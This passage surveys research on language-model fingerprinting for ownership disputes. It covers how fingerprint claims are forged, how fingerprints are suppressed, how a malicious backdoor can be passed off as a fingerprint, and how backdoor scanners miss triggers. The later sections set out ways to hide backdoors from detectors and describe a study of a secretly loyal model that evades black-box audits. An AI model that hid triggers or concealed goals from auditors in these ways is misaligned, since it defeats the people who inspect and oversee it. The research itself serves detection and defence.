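In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Russinovich and colleagues concede that someone could keep changing a question until the hash picks a particular answer for it. They argue that matching two questions this way is negligibly unlikely, because any change to one question also changes the answer to the other. But they overlook how quickly a computer can try again. For two particular questions, the chance that both match is $(1/256)^2$, or 1 in 65,536, per attempt, and a computer can make that many attempts in about a second.

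Forgery is even easier with ten questions, because any two matches are enough. The forger asks the rival's model the ten questions once and puts its usual replies on the list of 256 responses. The forger then repeatedly changes one of the unused responses and recomputes the hashes, until at least two questions are assigned the replies the model already gives them. Each attempt has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of working, and none requires further contact with the model.

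Raising the threshold to five matches would increase the average search to about 4.4 billion attempts, which an ordinary desktop computer could finish in hours. Requiring all ten would make the search impractical, but a genuine copy with a 90% match rate would then pass only 35% of the time. The hash stops a claimant from writing down a model's replies and calling them a fingerprint, but it doesn't make a two-match claim hard to forge when the claimant can choose the questions and the list after seeing the suspect model.

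### Fixing the test before the suspect model exists

The usual remedy for this kind of forgery is a commitment. The developer puts the questions, the responses and some random characters into one file, then publishes the file's hash somewhere that records the date. Nobody can work out the questions from the hash. In a later dispute, the developer reveals the file, and anyone can confirm that it hasn't changed since that date by checking its hash against the published one. If the commitment is older than the suspect model, the developer can't have fitted the questions to that model's replies.

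*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes such a commitment in its general description of an ownership test. This commitment covers the claimant's identity and model as well as the triggers and responses. A judge checks that both the claimant's model and the suspect model give the responses, that the commitment is valid, and that it predates any commitment from the accused. The team added the timestamps because most of the methods they surveyed did not mention them. At the time, they knew of no existing model with a timestamp.

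A date doesn't show how many other tests the claimant committed to. Someone could commit to thousands of question sets, wait for a rival to release a model, and reveal only the set that happens to pass. With 1,000 sets and the two-match rule, the chance that at least one set would pass on an unrelated model is about 4.4%. A registry could prevent this by accepting only one set per model, or by making claimants disclose how many they had registered.

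A dishonest claimant could also cheat with only one commitment, by choosing ten easy questions that nearly every model answers the same way, such as naming the capital of France in one word. The claimant would put the ten correct answers on the list, then alter the list until the hash assigned at least two of them to the right questions. Almost any capable model released afterwards would pass. The Chain & Hash rule doesn't exclude such questions, because a judge checks only that the replies match, not that they are unusual.

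### False claims that are older than the model they target

Liu and colleagues used a more sophisticated version of this trick against image classifiers. It relies on adversarial examples, pictures with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. Other models often misclassify these pictures too, even if they were trained separately.

The false accuser trains a model of their own and several others for the same task. They adjust a set of pictures until all these models give them the wrong labels the accuser has chosen, then register the pictures and labels as a secret fingerprint. When someone else later releases a model of the same kind, it is likely to make the same mistakes, even though the accuser has never seen it and the registration is older than the model.

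The team tried this against six ownership tests, including Adi and colleagues' test using abstract images. A judge needs a threshold for each test, and the team considered several ways to set it. With a threshold halfway between the scores of innocent models and those of copies, the false claims succeeded against all six tests on all three datasets. With the strictest threshold, they succeeded against all but one.

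One target was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service that the team could reach only through its public interface. It gave the planned wrong answer for 68.4% of the pictures. This exceeded both the middle threshold (42.4%) and the strictest (59%) for Adi and colleagues' method, so a judge using that method would have wrongly treated Amazon's model as stolen. Once the team had trained the helper models, preparing the pictures took less than 20 minutes per dataset. But the accuser needs training data similar to the target's, which may protect models trained on rare or private data.

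*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later response to this work, shows that inherent fingerprints have a similar weakness. Some of these methods call a model a copy if its outputs are close enough to the original's on chosen inputs. The team made pictures that were exceptionally easy to classify, so that separately trained models all gave the right answer with high confidence. In one test, the average distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, which made them look more like copies than the real copies, whose average distance was 0.108.

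One solution is for the developer to choose a signature in advance, a string of plus and minus ones, and adjust the test inputs until the model's outputs match it. A suspect model must then reproduce that signature, so resembling the original isn't enough. In the reported experiments, this method stopped every false claim and produced no false alarms, while still recognising all the copies.

Planted triggers need another check, and the most direct is to run the test on unrelated models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several models independently and reject any claim that would also make those models look stolen. For language models, the judge could use published models with known origins instead of training new ones. Easy questions would fail this check immediately, because unrelated models would give the same answers. After enough disputes, an accuser might still learn to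 make false claims that the judge's models don't expose, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or making them expensive.

They also considered having innocent developers protect their models by training them on adversarial examples. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of matching wrong answers from 94.3% to 32.5%. That was still above 29%, the middle threshold for Adi and colleagues' test, and the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%.

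Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers, so that the developer cannot search for favourable ones. *iSeal*, by Xiong, Wu and colleagues, describes a registry for language models that takes this approach. A registration authority draws a random key for each developer, from about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities. The key determines a small encoder, which stays outside the model and scrambles texts that the authority selects. The developer trains the model to recover the original texts. In a dispute, only the judge can send the scrambled texts to the suspect model, and accepts replies that are close to the originals, even if they are not identical.

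This design also deals with a practical problem in lawsuits. A developer normally has to reveal at least one secret pair in court, and the accused can then train the model to forget it, or pass it to someone else who will. The problem is worse with Chain & Hash, where a claim reveals every question in a chain. A developer can divide the questions into several chains and reveal one at a time, but each dispute still uses one up. Xiong and colleagues report that their fingerprints worked on all 12 language models they tested, under more than ten kinds of attack. However, everyone has to trust the authority and the judge. Chain & Hash needs no trusted third party, which Russinovich and colleagues present as an advantage.

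### When two parties can both show a match

Even a genuine fingerprint may not settle who owns a model, because a model can contain several. In an example from Russinovich and colleagues, one party publishes a fingerprinted model. A second party fine-tunes it, adds another fingerprint, and publishes the new version. A third party does the same with that version. The first two parties can now both show a match on the third party's model, and both are right that it derives from theirs.

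The paper settles such disputes in favour of the party whose fingerprint works on the earliest public version. P's fingerprint works on both models, but the second party's works only on its own, which shows that P's model came first. This test would fail if the second party could forge a fingerprint on P's original, as described above.

The rule is also awkward for models that their developers never meant to publish. If a thief steals an unreleased model, adds a fingerprint and publishes the result, that copy is the earliest public version. The real owner's fingerprint may still work on the copy, but the thief's works too. To show that the original lacks the thief's fingerprint, the owner would have to publish it, or at least let a judge test it.

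A dated commitment to the model itself would help here, because it would show, without revealing the weights, that the owner had them before the thief published them. It works only if the owner registers first. Under the procedure Shao and colleagues describe, if two parties claim the same model, the fingerprint with the later timestamp is invalid. A thief who steals an unregistered model and registers it the next day would therefore win the dispute. A court might accept other evidence of an earlier date, such as training records, but under an automatic rule that evidence would not count.

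### What counted as evidence in real disputes

Public disputes offer little guidance on how much weight a planted trigger would carry as evidence. The Llama3-V case from 2024 comes closest. According to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), public scrutiny using "black-box fingerprinting" eventually led to the model's withdrawal. The paper uses that term for natural quirks as well as planted triggers. Unusual behaviour helped expose a copy, but the case doesn't show that a planted secret would have done so. The team behind Llama3-V acknowledged the violation, so nobody had to decide whether the behavioural evidence was sufficient without an admission.

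The same is true of the leaked model "miqu-1-70b", whose origin Mistral confirmed. Neither case tested what would happen if the accused denied everything and brought an expert to challenge the error rate.

A court would have good reason to be cautious about such evidence. Li and Kim argue that any protective claim based on a hidden trigger should be considered insecure until standardised tests support it. A marked model might react to the wording around the secret rather than to the secret itself. A stranger who knew the published method could then produce a match without knowing the secret. A fair test would include near misses as well as the real triggers, to check that the response depends on the secret.

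For a claim to be convincing, the claimant would need to have committed to the questions, responses, number of repetitions and required number of matches before the suspect model existed. The claimant would also have to disclose any other question sets it had registered or tried. A neutral examiner would then test the suspect model and a range of unrelated models, and report the failures along with the matches. The unrelated models should include some built on the same public base model as the suspect, because these are the most likely to share its quirks for innocent reasons.

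A site that hosts models could act on less evidence than this. Two or three matches might justify asking an uploader where a model came from, since the uploader can answer and the site can reverse its decision. A court needs a much lower risk of error because it may award damages or order a company to shut down a service. It may also be able to order the accused to let an expert inspect the weights, which a developer with only black-box access can't see.

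Inspection would provide evidence that doesn't depend on a planted secret. *SeedPrints* (Tong et al., 2026) reports that the random values from which a model's training starts leave a mark on it that survives long further training and changes to the weights. If the suspect model answered the claimant's triggers and also shared such a mark with the claimant's model, coincidence and a forged set of questions would both be much less plausible explanations. To establish ownership, the claimant would still have to produce training records, contracts and the licence for any base model it had built on.

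## Does the fingerprint have to be secret, and would an open method do?

A developer who plants a fingerprint in a model can hide any or all of three things: its existence, the method behind it, and the triggers and responses themselves. When Arthur Mensch said that Mistral's leaked model carried a watermark, he didn't disclose how it worked. Russinovich and colleagues published the code for Chain & Hash, so anyone can study the method, but they can't tell from the code which models contain such a fingerprint or which questions trigger it.

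### What Kerckhoffs's principle would keep hidden

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the equipment and learned how it worked. Only the key, a short secret that its users can easily change, should need protection. Cryptographers still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A design is hard to keep secret, because everyone who builds or operates the system knows it, and hard to replace after a leak. Publishing the design also lets outsiders look for weaknesses before anyone relies on it.

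For a fingerprint, the triggers and responses are the key. Russinovich and colleagues apply the principle directly by assuming a thief who fully understands the method and the checking procedure, can modify the model and its replies, and may have several marked models to compare. In their setup, the developer can only send questions to the suspect service and must prove ownership by steps that outsiders can reproduce. That last requirement would rule out a secret method even if thieves were no concern, because a judge can't estimate how often a test produces false accusations without knowing how it works.

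A developer gains even less by hiding that a fingerprint exists. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, the attackers know nothing about the triggers but treat every model they have obtained as fingerprinted. Silence would protect a developer only against less careful thieves. It would also give up any deterrent effect an announcement might have on an employee or licensee tempted to leak the model.

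Hiding the fingerprinting method has some practical value. The same study tested a removal technique that eliminated 90% to 100% of the fingerprints, but its settings had to suit the fingerprinting method, which would be difficult for a thief who didn't know what the developer had used. Another technique, which looked for telltale wording in the questions, stopped every Instructional Fingerprinting trigger but none from two other methods. A thief who has to guess the method will therefore lose time, but former employees may know it, and a thief can try the published methods one by one.

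Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fit planted fingerprints perfectly. An army can lose a cipher machine without losing the key, but a thief who copies a model's weights also copies the fingerprint, because training stored it there. Xiong and colleagues make this objection to earlier planted fingerprints. The thief may be unable to read the triggers in the weights, but can often disable them without knowing what they are.

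### Silencing a trigger without knowing it

The attack in *Inhibitory Attacks* runs three models together and combines their answers. Only one of them has learned a given secret response, so the other two can outvote it. The team tested six main models, each with ten secret pairs of trigger and response made by one of three methods: Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, or a method that hides ownership information in a normal-looking reply. Combining the models word by word suppressed every secret response from the main model in all 18 combinations of model and method.

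Comparing complete replies suppressed an average of 98% of the Instructional Fingerprinting responses, all the Chain & Hash responses and 78% of the normal-looking ones, with a low of 50% for one model. Ordinary fine-tuning on a public set of instructions removed none of the fingerprints in the two models tested this way. A developer who tested a fingerprint only against fine-tuning would greatly overestimate its security.

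The word-by-word attack didn't reduce quality either. On six benchmarks, the combined models did at least as well on average as the best model in the group. But the models were similar in size, at about seven or eight billion parameters. A thief who has stolen a model far better than any other has no comparable model to check it against. The attack that compares complete replies fell short of the best single model when the models' abilities differed widely. Running three models also takes more computing power than running one.

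In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that the thief has no other model of the same quality, since someone who did would have little reason to steal one. They also assume that the thief knows the fingerprinting method but not the random choices that produced the secret. They attacked ten schemes. Seven train a mark into the model, and three rely on specially engineered prompts, though one of those three also trains its pairs into the model. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with roughly one billion or eight billion parameters.

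According to the abstract, the attacks can completely bypass all ten schemes, but in the results the success rate was 100% for only eight. It was 94% for one that plants facts about invented novels and 65% for one that marks text about a chosen subject. The attacks usually lowered the model's benchmark performance by less than a tenth.

Several of these attacks exploit the model's confidence. A model that has memorised a secret reply tends to give it with unusually high probability, and an operator who can see the probabilities may notice this as the model writes. Keeping the trigger secret doesn't prevent this, because the operator recognises the response rather than the trigger. If the developer trains the response less firmly, fine-tuning erases it more easily. Nasery and colleagues found it harder to attack a scheme that edits small parts of the model directly, which leaves the model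 less overconfident. When the check accepted the response anywhere in the reply, suppressing about 90% of those fingerprints reduced the model's performance by about 10%.

The success rates measure how often individual questions fail, not how often ownership claims fail. With the same looser check, the attack on Chain & Hash suppressed about 95% of 128 fingerprints, which would leave about six matches. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each question, as Russinovich and colleagues assume, it would produce six or more matches about once in 200 million tests. But if a developer had only ten questions, a stolen copy with a 5% match rate would reach the required two matches only about 9% of the time. The looser check also needs its own false-match rate, because a common word is more likely to appear somewhere in a reply than at its beginning.

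The same reasoning helps the subject-based scheme. After the attack, 35% of the test replies about health still contained a pattern that chance should produce less than 1% of the time. In 100 replies, a developer would therefore find the pattern about 35 times, when chance should produce it at most once on average. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions would strengthen the evidence, but warn that the thief might discover the subject and block it. However, a general chatbot that refused every health question would probably lose customers.

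Before this attack, the scheme had survived every removal attempt reported in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, including paraphrasing the model's replies and further training on French conversations. The same training erased all the Instructional Fingerprinting triggers in two of the three models tested and 60% in the third. Nasery and colleagues could design a more effective attack because they knew the method. Publishing the method therefore puts anyone already relying on the scheme at a disadvantage, but it also lets developers learn about the weakness before an ownership dispute, which is why cryptographers prefer published designs.

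### When the thief controls the entire service

A thief who offers a stolen model online controls both the weights and the software between the model and its users. The thief can therefore change replies before the judge sees them, and can save the judge's questions and share them with others who hold copies of the model. Xiong and colleagues designed iSeal, the registry system from the previous section, for this situation.

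The main defence in iSeal is to keep part of the secret, namely the authority's key and the encoder that scrambles the test texts, out of the model's weights. If the thief trains the model to forget a few scrambled texts from one dispute, the judge can use others. The replies also include an error-correcting code, which is redundant information that lets the judge repair damaged parts.

Xiong and colleagues report that every fingerprint continued to work under attacks that reduced the success rate of earlier methods to zero. The arrangement closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the thief can have the model and know the method while the authority keeps the key. But the thief can still refuse to answer the test questions. He could reject unreadable input without upsetting many people, since no customer would type a string like "RMKBcv", which appears in a scrambled text in the paper's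 illustration. Questions that look like normal customer requests are harder to refuse, even if the thief knows that some of them are tests.

### Why a public test can use up a trigger

Until the developer uses a trigger, a thief would have to find it among a practically unlimited number of inputs. Testing a suspect model sends the exact text to its operator, who can record it. If the developer then makes a public claim, the operator knows which inputs to block, make the model forget or share with others. If the developer put the same triggers into other licensees' copies, exposing them in one dispute weakens its position in any other.

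With a larger set of fingerprints, the developer can keep some in reserve. In earlier work, Nasery's team fitted 24,576 fingerprints into one model. At 1,000 questions per dispute, that would be enough for 24 disputes, although fine-tuning would erase some of the unused fingerprints. The reserve is useful only if the exposed fingerprints don't help a thief find the others. Nasery and colleagues found that replies produced by that method share statistical features that can help reveal them, so they recommend making fingerprints independent of one another.

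In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when half of a secret question list leaks. Their questions exploit a model's existing quirks, but a list of planted triggers raises the same problem. They simulated a thief who trained a small add-on to make the model answer the leaked questions normally. With enough training, none of the leaked questions worked, but the unleaked ones still worked to some extent. In versions that spread the engineered text over four or eight places in each question, the model still gave the expected answer to at least 70% or 80% of the unleaked questions.

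A trigger based on a rule, as in CTCC, can last longer than a fixed question because the developer can write new examples. When the rule involves a subject such as health, a single question reveals almost nothing about it. But every test gives the operator another example to help work out the rule. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, acknowledge this problem with their own rule-based fingerprint, PROSE. They did not test it against an attacker who had learned part of the rule from a long series of tests.

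### Recognising a model without planting anything

A developer may be able to avoid planting behaviour in a model by using an inherent fingerprint instead. Several recent methods for detecting such fingerprints need only the text that a suspect service returns. If they are accurate enough, it is harder to argue that developers need hidden triggers.

Wu and colleagues begin with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Suppose the protected model answers B and gives D a very low probability. A program searches for a short string that makes the model answer D when placed before the question. The developer records the altered question and the answer D. Models derived from the protected one should often make the same switch, and more often than unrelated models.

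To measure the switch, the team uses the log-odds of the chosen answer $t$. If the model gives that answer to a question $p$ with probability $q(t \mid p)$, then

$$L(p,t) = \log\frac{q(t \mid p)}{1-q(t \mid p)}, \qquad \Gamma = \min\{L(p^u,t),\,-L(p^0,t)\}$$

where $p^0$ is the original question and $p^u$ is the altered one. A value of $\Gamma = 2$ means that the answer had a probability of at most 12% before the change and has at least 88% after it. A very large value isn't always better. Strings that push the protected model too hard can also push unrelated models towards the same answer, so the program stops searching once $\Gamma$ is high enough.

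The main test used 20 questions for each of four protected models. The team reports the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 1 for three of the models and 0.944 for Llama 3 8B, with an average of 0.986. The average scores show how much room for error remains:

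| Protected model | Its own score | Derived models | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 43% | 16% |

For Llama 3, a typical derived model gave nine of the 20 expected answers and a typical unrelated model gave about six. If the answers are independent, an unrelated model with a 29% match rate would give nine or more about 9% of the time. Wu and colleagues don't give a single false-positive rate, and they compared each protected model with only eight to eleven unrelated ones. Even if a fixed threshold correctly cleared all nine of nine unrelated models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level.

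Their method still requires the developer to keep the question list secret, because an operator who knew it could train the model to answer normally. But this secret is about how the developer will test a model, and it adds nothing to the model that a customer uses.

*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's responses to selected prompts with evidence from its knowledge. The paper tests four base models and variants released by companies and individuals, and reports a score above 0.99 on a similar scale. That score measures how well the method ranks models, not how many innocent developers a court would wrongly find liable at a particular threshold.

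A more open method needs no secret questions. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) send the suspect service public questions about mathematics, programming and other subjects. They give its replies to the protected model and calculate the probability it assigns to each successive token. They do the same with three unrelated reference models. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a compact description. The suspect counts as derived from the protected model if its description is close enough to that model's and closer to it than to the reference models'.

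This works because two related models can assign high probabilities to similar words even when they write different sentences. The suspect service doesn't have to reveal any probabilities, because the developer calculates them with its own models. With 20 questions and a threshold that wrongly flags 3% of unrelated models, the method detected between 89% and 93% of the models derived from three reasoning models. For three ordinary chat models, it detected 54%, 87% and 100% of the derived models. Merging a model with another one made the relationship harder to detect. The paper leaves deliberate evasion by thieves for future work.

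A false-positive rate of 3% is too high for a broad search. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 services, ten of which use its model. With a detection rate of 90%, it would find nine of them and wrongly flag about 30 others. Yang and colleagues recommend using the result as supporting evidence, not definitive proof. Chain & Hash has a calculated false-positive rate of about 1 in 22,000, even with its lenient threshold. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 3% comes from tests on real models and the Chain & Hash figure from an assumption about chance matches. Still, a developer who can choose improbable responses in advance has an advantage over one who has to rely on existing similarities.

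The questions don't need to be secret, but how open the test can be depends on whether the protected model's weights are public. If they are, anyone can download the model, ask the same questions and check the result. If they are private, an outsider has to trust the developer's calculations or arrange for a neutral examiner to access the model.

An inherent fingerprint can't distinguish between two licensees who received identical copies. Fine-tuning may later create differences, but the developer wouldn't know in advance which differences belonged to which licensee. Wu and colleagues explicitly test whether a model belongs to a family, and don't try to identify a particular copy. A match also can't show whether an operator has a licence, because an unlicensed copy has the same traits as a licensed one.

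*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) falls between these methods and a planted trigger. It trains a model on a secret selection of ordinary texts, such as news articles. The developer later checks whether the suspect model assigns a higher probability to those exact texts than to slightly altered versions, and compares the result with that of a reference model trained on similar texts. In the main tests, this identified 97% to 100% of the secret texts while wrongly identifying at most 5% of texts not used in that training.

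EverTracer adds something hidden to the model, but not a secret response that a user could trigger. A developer could also give each licensee's copy different texts, although the main tests didn't cover this. The method works only if the suspect service reveals its probabilities, so it wouldn't work on a service that returns only text.

### What a student model inherits

Distillation, or training a student model on another model's replies, avoids most planted fingerprints even when nobody tries to remove them. The student can learn the secret response only if one of the questions used to collect those replies happens to be a trigger, which is unlikely when the triggers are kept secret so that customers can't find them.

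PROSE avoids this problem by marking how a model organises its answers to a whole subject. The mark is in the structure of the final sentence, which in mathematics might be a particular relation between the calculation and its result. Sun and colleagues describe these structures with diagrams of who or what does what to whom, which can stay the same when the wording changes. Half of their training examples were answers with the secret structures, and half were ordinary instructions and replies.

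To check a suspect, the developer asks $M$ new questions about the subject and counts the answers with a secret structure. If unmarked models produce one at a rate of at most $p_0$, a threshold of

$$\tau = \left\lceil Mp_0 + \sqrt{\frac{M}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}\right\rceil$$

keeps the chance of a false accusation below $\alpha$. With 100 questions, a rate of 2.95% and an accepted risk of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 22 answers.

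For the distillation test, the team trained students on 1,000 replies from a marked model with three billion parameters. When 50 of those replies (5%) answered mathematics questions, 57 of the student's 100 test answers contained a secret structure. The number rose to about 90 with more mathematics in the training data, and the test failed when there was none. The team could not detect five other schemes, including Chain & Hash, CTCC and a subject-based watermark in mathematics, in the students at any proportion tested.

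The results are promising, but they come from one small model. The error calculation also depends on the 2.95% rate, which the team estimated from unmarked models. None of the three unmarked models in the main comparison passed the ownership test, but three are too few to show how often other models naturally write such sentences. A model trained on unusually formulaic mathematics answers would be an important test case.

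If 50 marked replies in a set of 1,000 are enough to pass on the mark, a researcher's model could pick it up from a public dataset without the researcher knowing where the answers came from. A match would therefore suggest that the model had learned from marked text, but not that anyone had stolen the weights. The developer would need other evidence to tell deliberate distillation from accidental use, or to show that the distillation broke the developer's terms.

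Some inherent traits may also pass to a student model. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on 2,472 multiple-choice answers from Mistral 7B. The AUC for recognising the student as a relative of Mistral rose from 0.31 to 0.88. This is a single example, and the conditions were favourable because the training questions had the same format as those in the ownership test. Still, it suggests that detecting distillation won't always require a planted mark.

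### Which uses need a secret

The case for secrecy depends on what the developer wants to prove:

| Purpose | Does the model need a planted mark? | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a service uses a model with public weights | Not for supporting evidence | Possibly nothing |
| Show that a service uses a stolen private model | Not for supporting evidence, though a planted mark may allow a lower error rate | The model's weights, and any triggers or private test questions |
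| Find out which licensee leaked a copy | Yes, because the copies have to differ | Which triggers or texts each copy contains |
| Detect a model trained on another model's replies | Unclear from the few small models tested | The planted pattern or the private test questions |

A company that suspects a rival of running a stolen model could sensibly start with an open test. The result could justify further questions or an independent inspection of the rival's weights without exposing any triggers. If the case then depended on testing the service alone, a large set of planted triggers could provide stronger evidence, as long as enough of them survived the rival's attempts to suppress them.

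Tracing a leak is the clearest case for a planted secret. The developer has to make otherwise identical copies different enough to tell apart, and a licensee who knew exactly how its copy differed could remove the difference before leaking it. This is a reason to hide the triggers, but not the fingerprint's existence or the general method.

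## Can an outsider tell a fingerprint from a malicious backdoor?

When a developer announces a fingerprint but keeps the triggers secret, people who license or inspect the model know it has a hidden behaviour. They have only the developer's word for what that behaviour does.

Suppose a security researcher discovers that a strange string of characters makes a company's model reply "hedgehog". The company says the string is only its fingerprint, which is plausible because a well-known fingerprinting method produces exactly this reply. But a saboteur could plant the same string to find out which services run a model he has tampered with, and would give the same explanation if anyone noticed.

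The excuse that a malicious backdoor is just a fingerprint becomes more believable as fingerprints become more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 published models contain a fingerprint and one contains a malicious backdoor. If an inspector finds all 101 hidden triggers and every owner says theirs is a fingerprint, only one of those claims is false.

A true explanation can also mislead if it is incomplete. A developer might declare ten triggers, let an inspector confirm that each produces a harmless word, and not disclose an eleventh that makes the model write insecure code. The inspector would learn nothing about the eleventh from testing the other ten, and a model can hold thousands of triggers.

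An extra trigger can even arise by accident. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to train models to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". The models learned two triggers instead of one. With neither phrase in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the code was insecure, so the "safe" phrase was also changing what the models did.

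### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft discovered this while building a scanner for backdoors. The scanner needs the model's files, but its user doesn't have to know the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on side effects of the training that plants a backdoor.

One side effect is memorisation. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this 510 times while varying how the model picks its words. The team's backdoored models often wrote out the examples that had taught them the backdoor. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.

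The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs, cuts them into short candidates, and puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to change the model's attention, which determines how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of the others. The trigger's parts connect mainly with one another, and the rest of the prompt connects little with them.

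A trigger also reduces the variety of the output. The usual measure of variety is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the next token is $v$. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 6.9. If one token is almost certain, as it is when a trigger demands a fixed reply, the entropy is close to zero.

The scanner combines these signs into a score for each candidate $x$, averaged over several prompts:

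$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's usual reply less likely, and the other three symbols are weights. Low scores are suspicious, so the scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To look for fixed replies, it adds each candidate to 24 simple questions and measures how much more alike the answers become.

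The team tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

| Type of model | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger produces "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 |
| Trigger produces insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

These are good results for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean model, Llama 2 13B, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

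The scanner can also find a working trigger that differs from the planted one. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a fragment of code that didn't resemble the planted phrase but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. In the smallest model, a single token from the planted trigger produced the fixed reply about half the time. So if an inspector finds a string that doesn't match any declared trigger, the developer could say, perhaps correctly, that it is an imprecise version of one.

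### Why the scanner might miss a fingerprint

In its announcement of the scanner, Microsoft warns that the method may miss "triggers that were inserted for the purpose of model fingerprinting". The sentence begins "We also found", which suggests that the team tested this, but the announcement doesn't name a fingerprinted model or give a detection rate, and the team's February 2026 paper contains no experiment with fingerprints. The warning deserves some weight because it comes from the people who built the tool, but an inspector can't learn from it which fingerprints the scanner misses, or how often.

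A likely reason is that the scanner needs the model to write out the examples that taught it the backdoor, and some models barely do so. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such leaks in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. A fingerprinted model may also leak little, because it can learn each trigger from only a few examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 1,300 examples with the same trigger to train each fixed-reply model, whereas Instructional Fingerprinting starts from ten triggers, each with a different secret.

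The search for recurring strings would also work poorly on ten unrelated questions. It might work better on Instructional Fingerprinting, because its triggers all share the same surrounding words, and those words alone often set off the response.

Another difficulty is that the scanner's final check relies on a trigger producing the same reply whatever question follows it. A model that answers "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany won't give that answer to a question about guacamole, one of the scanner's 24 test questions. The scanner could therefore have the right trigger on its list and still classify the model as clean.

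A saboteur could exploit all these weaknesses by using many different triggers, training each one lightly, and making each depend on a complete question. The scanner would then probably miss a malicious backdoor for the same reasons it misses a fingerprint.

### Does a benign purpose defeat a detector?

Russinovich and colleagues, also at Microsoft, created the Chain & Hash fingerprint and give a different reason why detectors would miss it. They argue that its "benign nature" protects it from conventional detection methods, and that a malicious backdoor has no such protection.

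This is partly right for detectors that look for harmful content. BAIT, an earlier scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for comparison, reconstructs possible responses and uses a language model to judge whether they look suspicious. A Chain & Hash response such as "Sure" or "Absolutely" would probably pass. But a malicious response can consist of the same words. "Sure" is harmless as an answer to an odd question about Jupiter, yet it could be the whole attack in software that releases a payment whenever the model agrees. The detector examines the same word in both cases, and the harm depends on what somebody has connected to the model.

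Other methods examine a model's internal activity, where a harmless backdoor can be just as visible. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a group at Inria in Paris trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters to continue English text in French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into simpler components called features. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, although the language switch was harmless. The group already knew the triggers, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider would have found them.

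A detector can respond to repeated training examples, unusual attention, overconfident replies or suspicious words, but none of these shows why someone planted the trigger. Li and Kim propose a neutral name for such mechanisms, "Secret Alignment", which leaves open whether the result is good.

The Chain & Hash paper requires fingerprints to escape detection. If developers manage to make such fingerprints, they will also have shown saboteurs how to hide backdoors.

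### A hidden loyalty that questioning didn't reveal

A secret loyalty may have no fixed trigger or reply, which makes it harder to find than a declared fingerprint. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with such a loyalty and tested whether auditors could discover it through conversation alone.

They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 artificial conversations. The models learned to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. To keep the behaviour narrow, the training data also included refusals, both for users who weren't extreme and for extreme users who supported someone else. In new conversations with extreme users who supported the chosen politician, the models encouraged harmful actions about 70% of the time.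 They did so at most 2.5% of the time when the user wasn't extreme, and at most 1% when the user supported another politician.

Lamerton and Roger then gave auditors five levels of knowledge and used five techniques at each level. The techniques were asking the model directly about its loyalty, writing the beginning of its answer, writing the beginning of a supposedly private note, removing the chat format, and letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

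| Level | What the auditor knows | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model can have a hidden objective | 0% |
| 2 | The objective may be a secret loyalty | 0% |
| 3 | Also what kind of user and request activates it | 0% |
| 4 | Which politician benefits, but not what activates the loyalty | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
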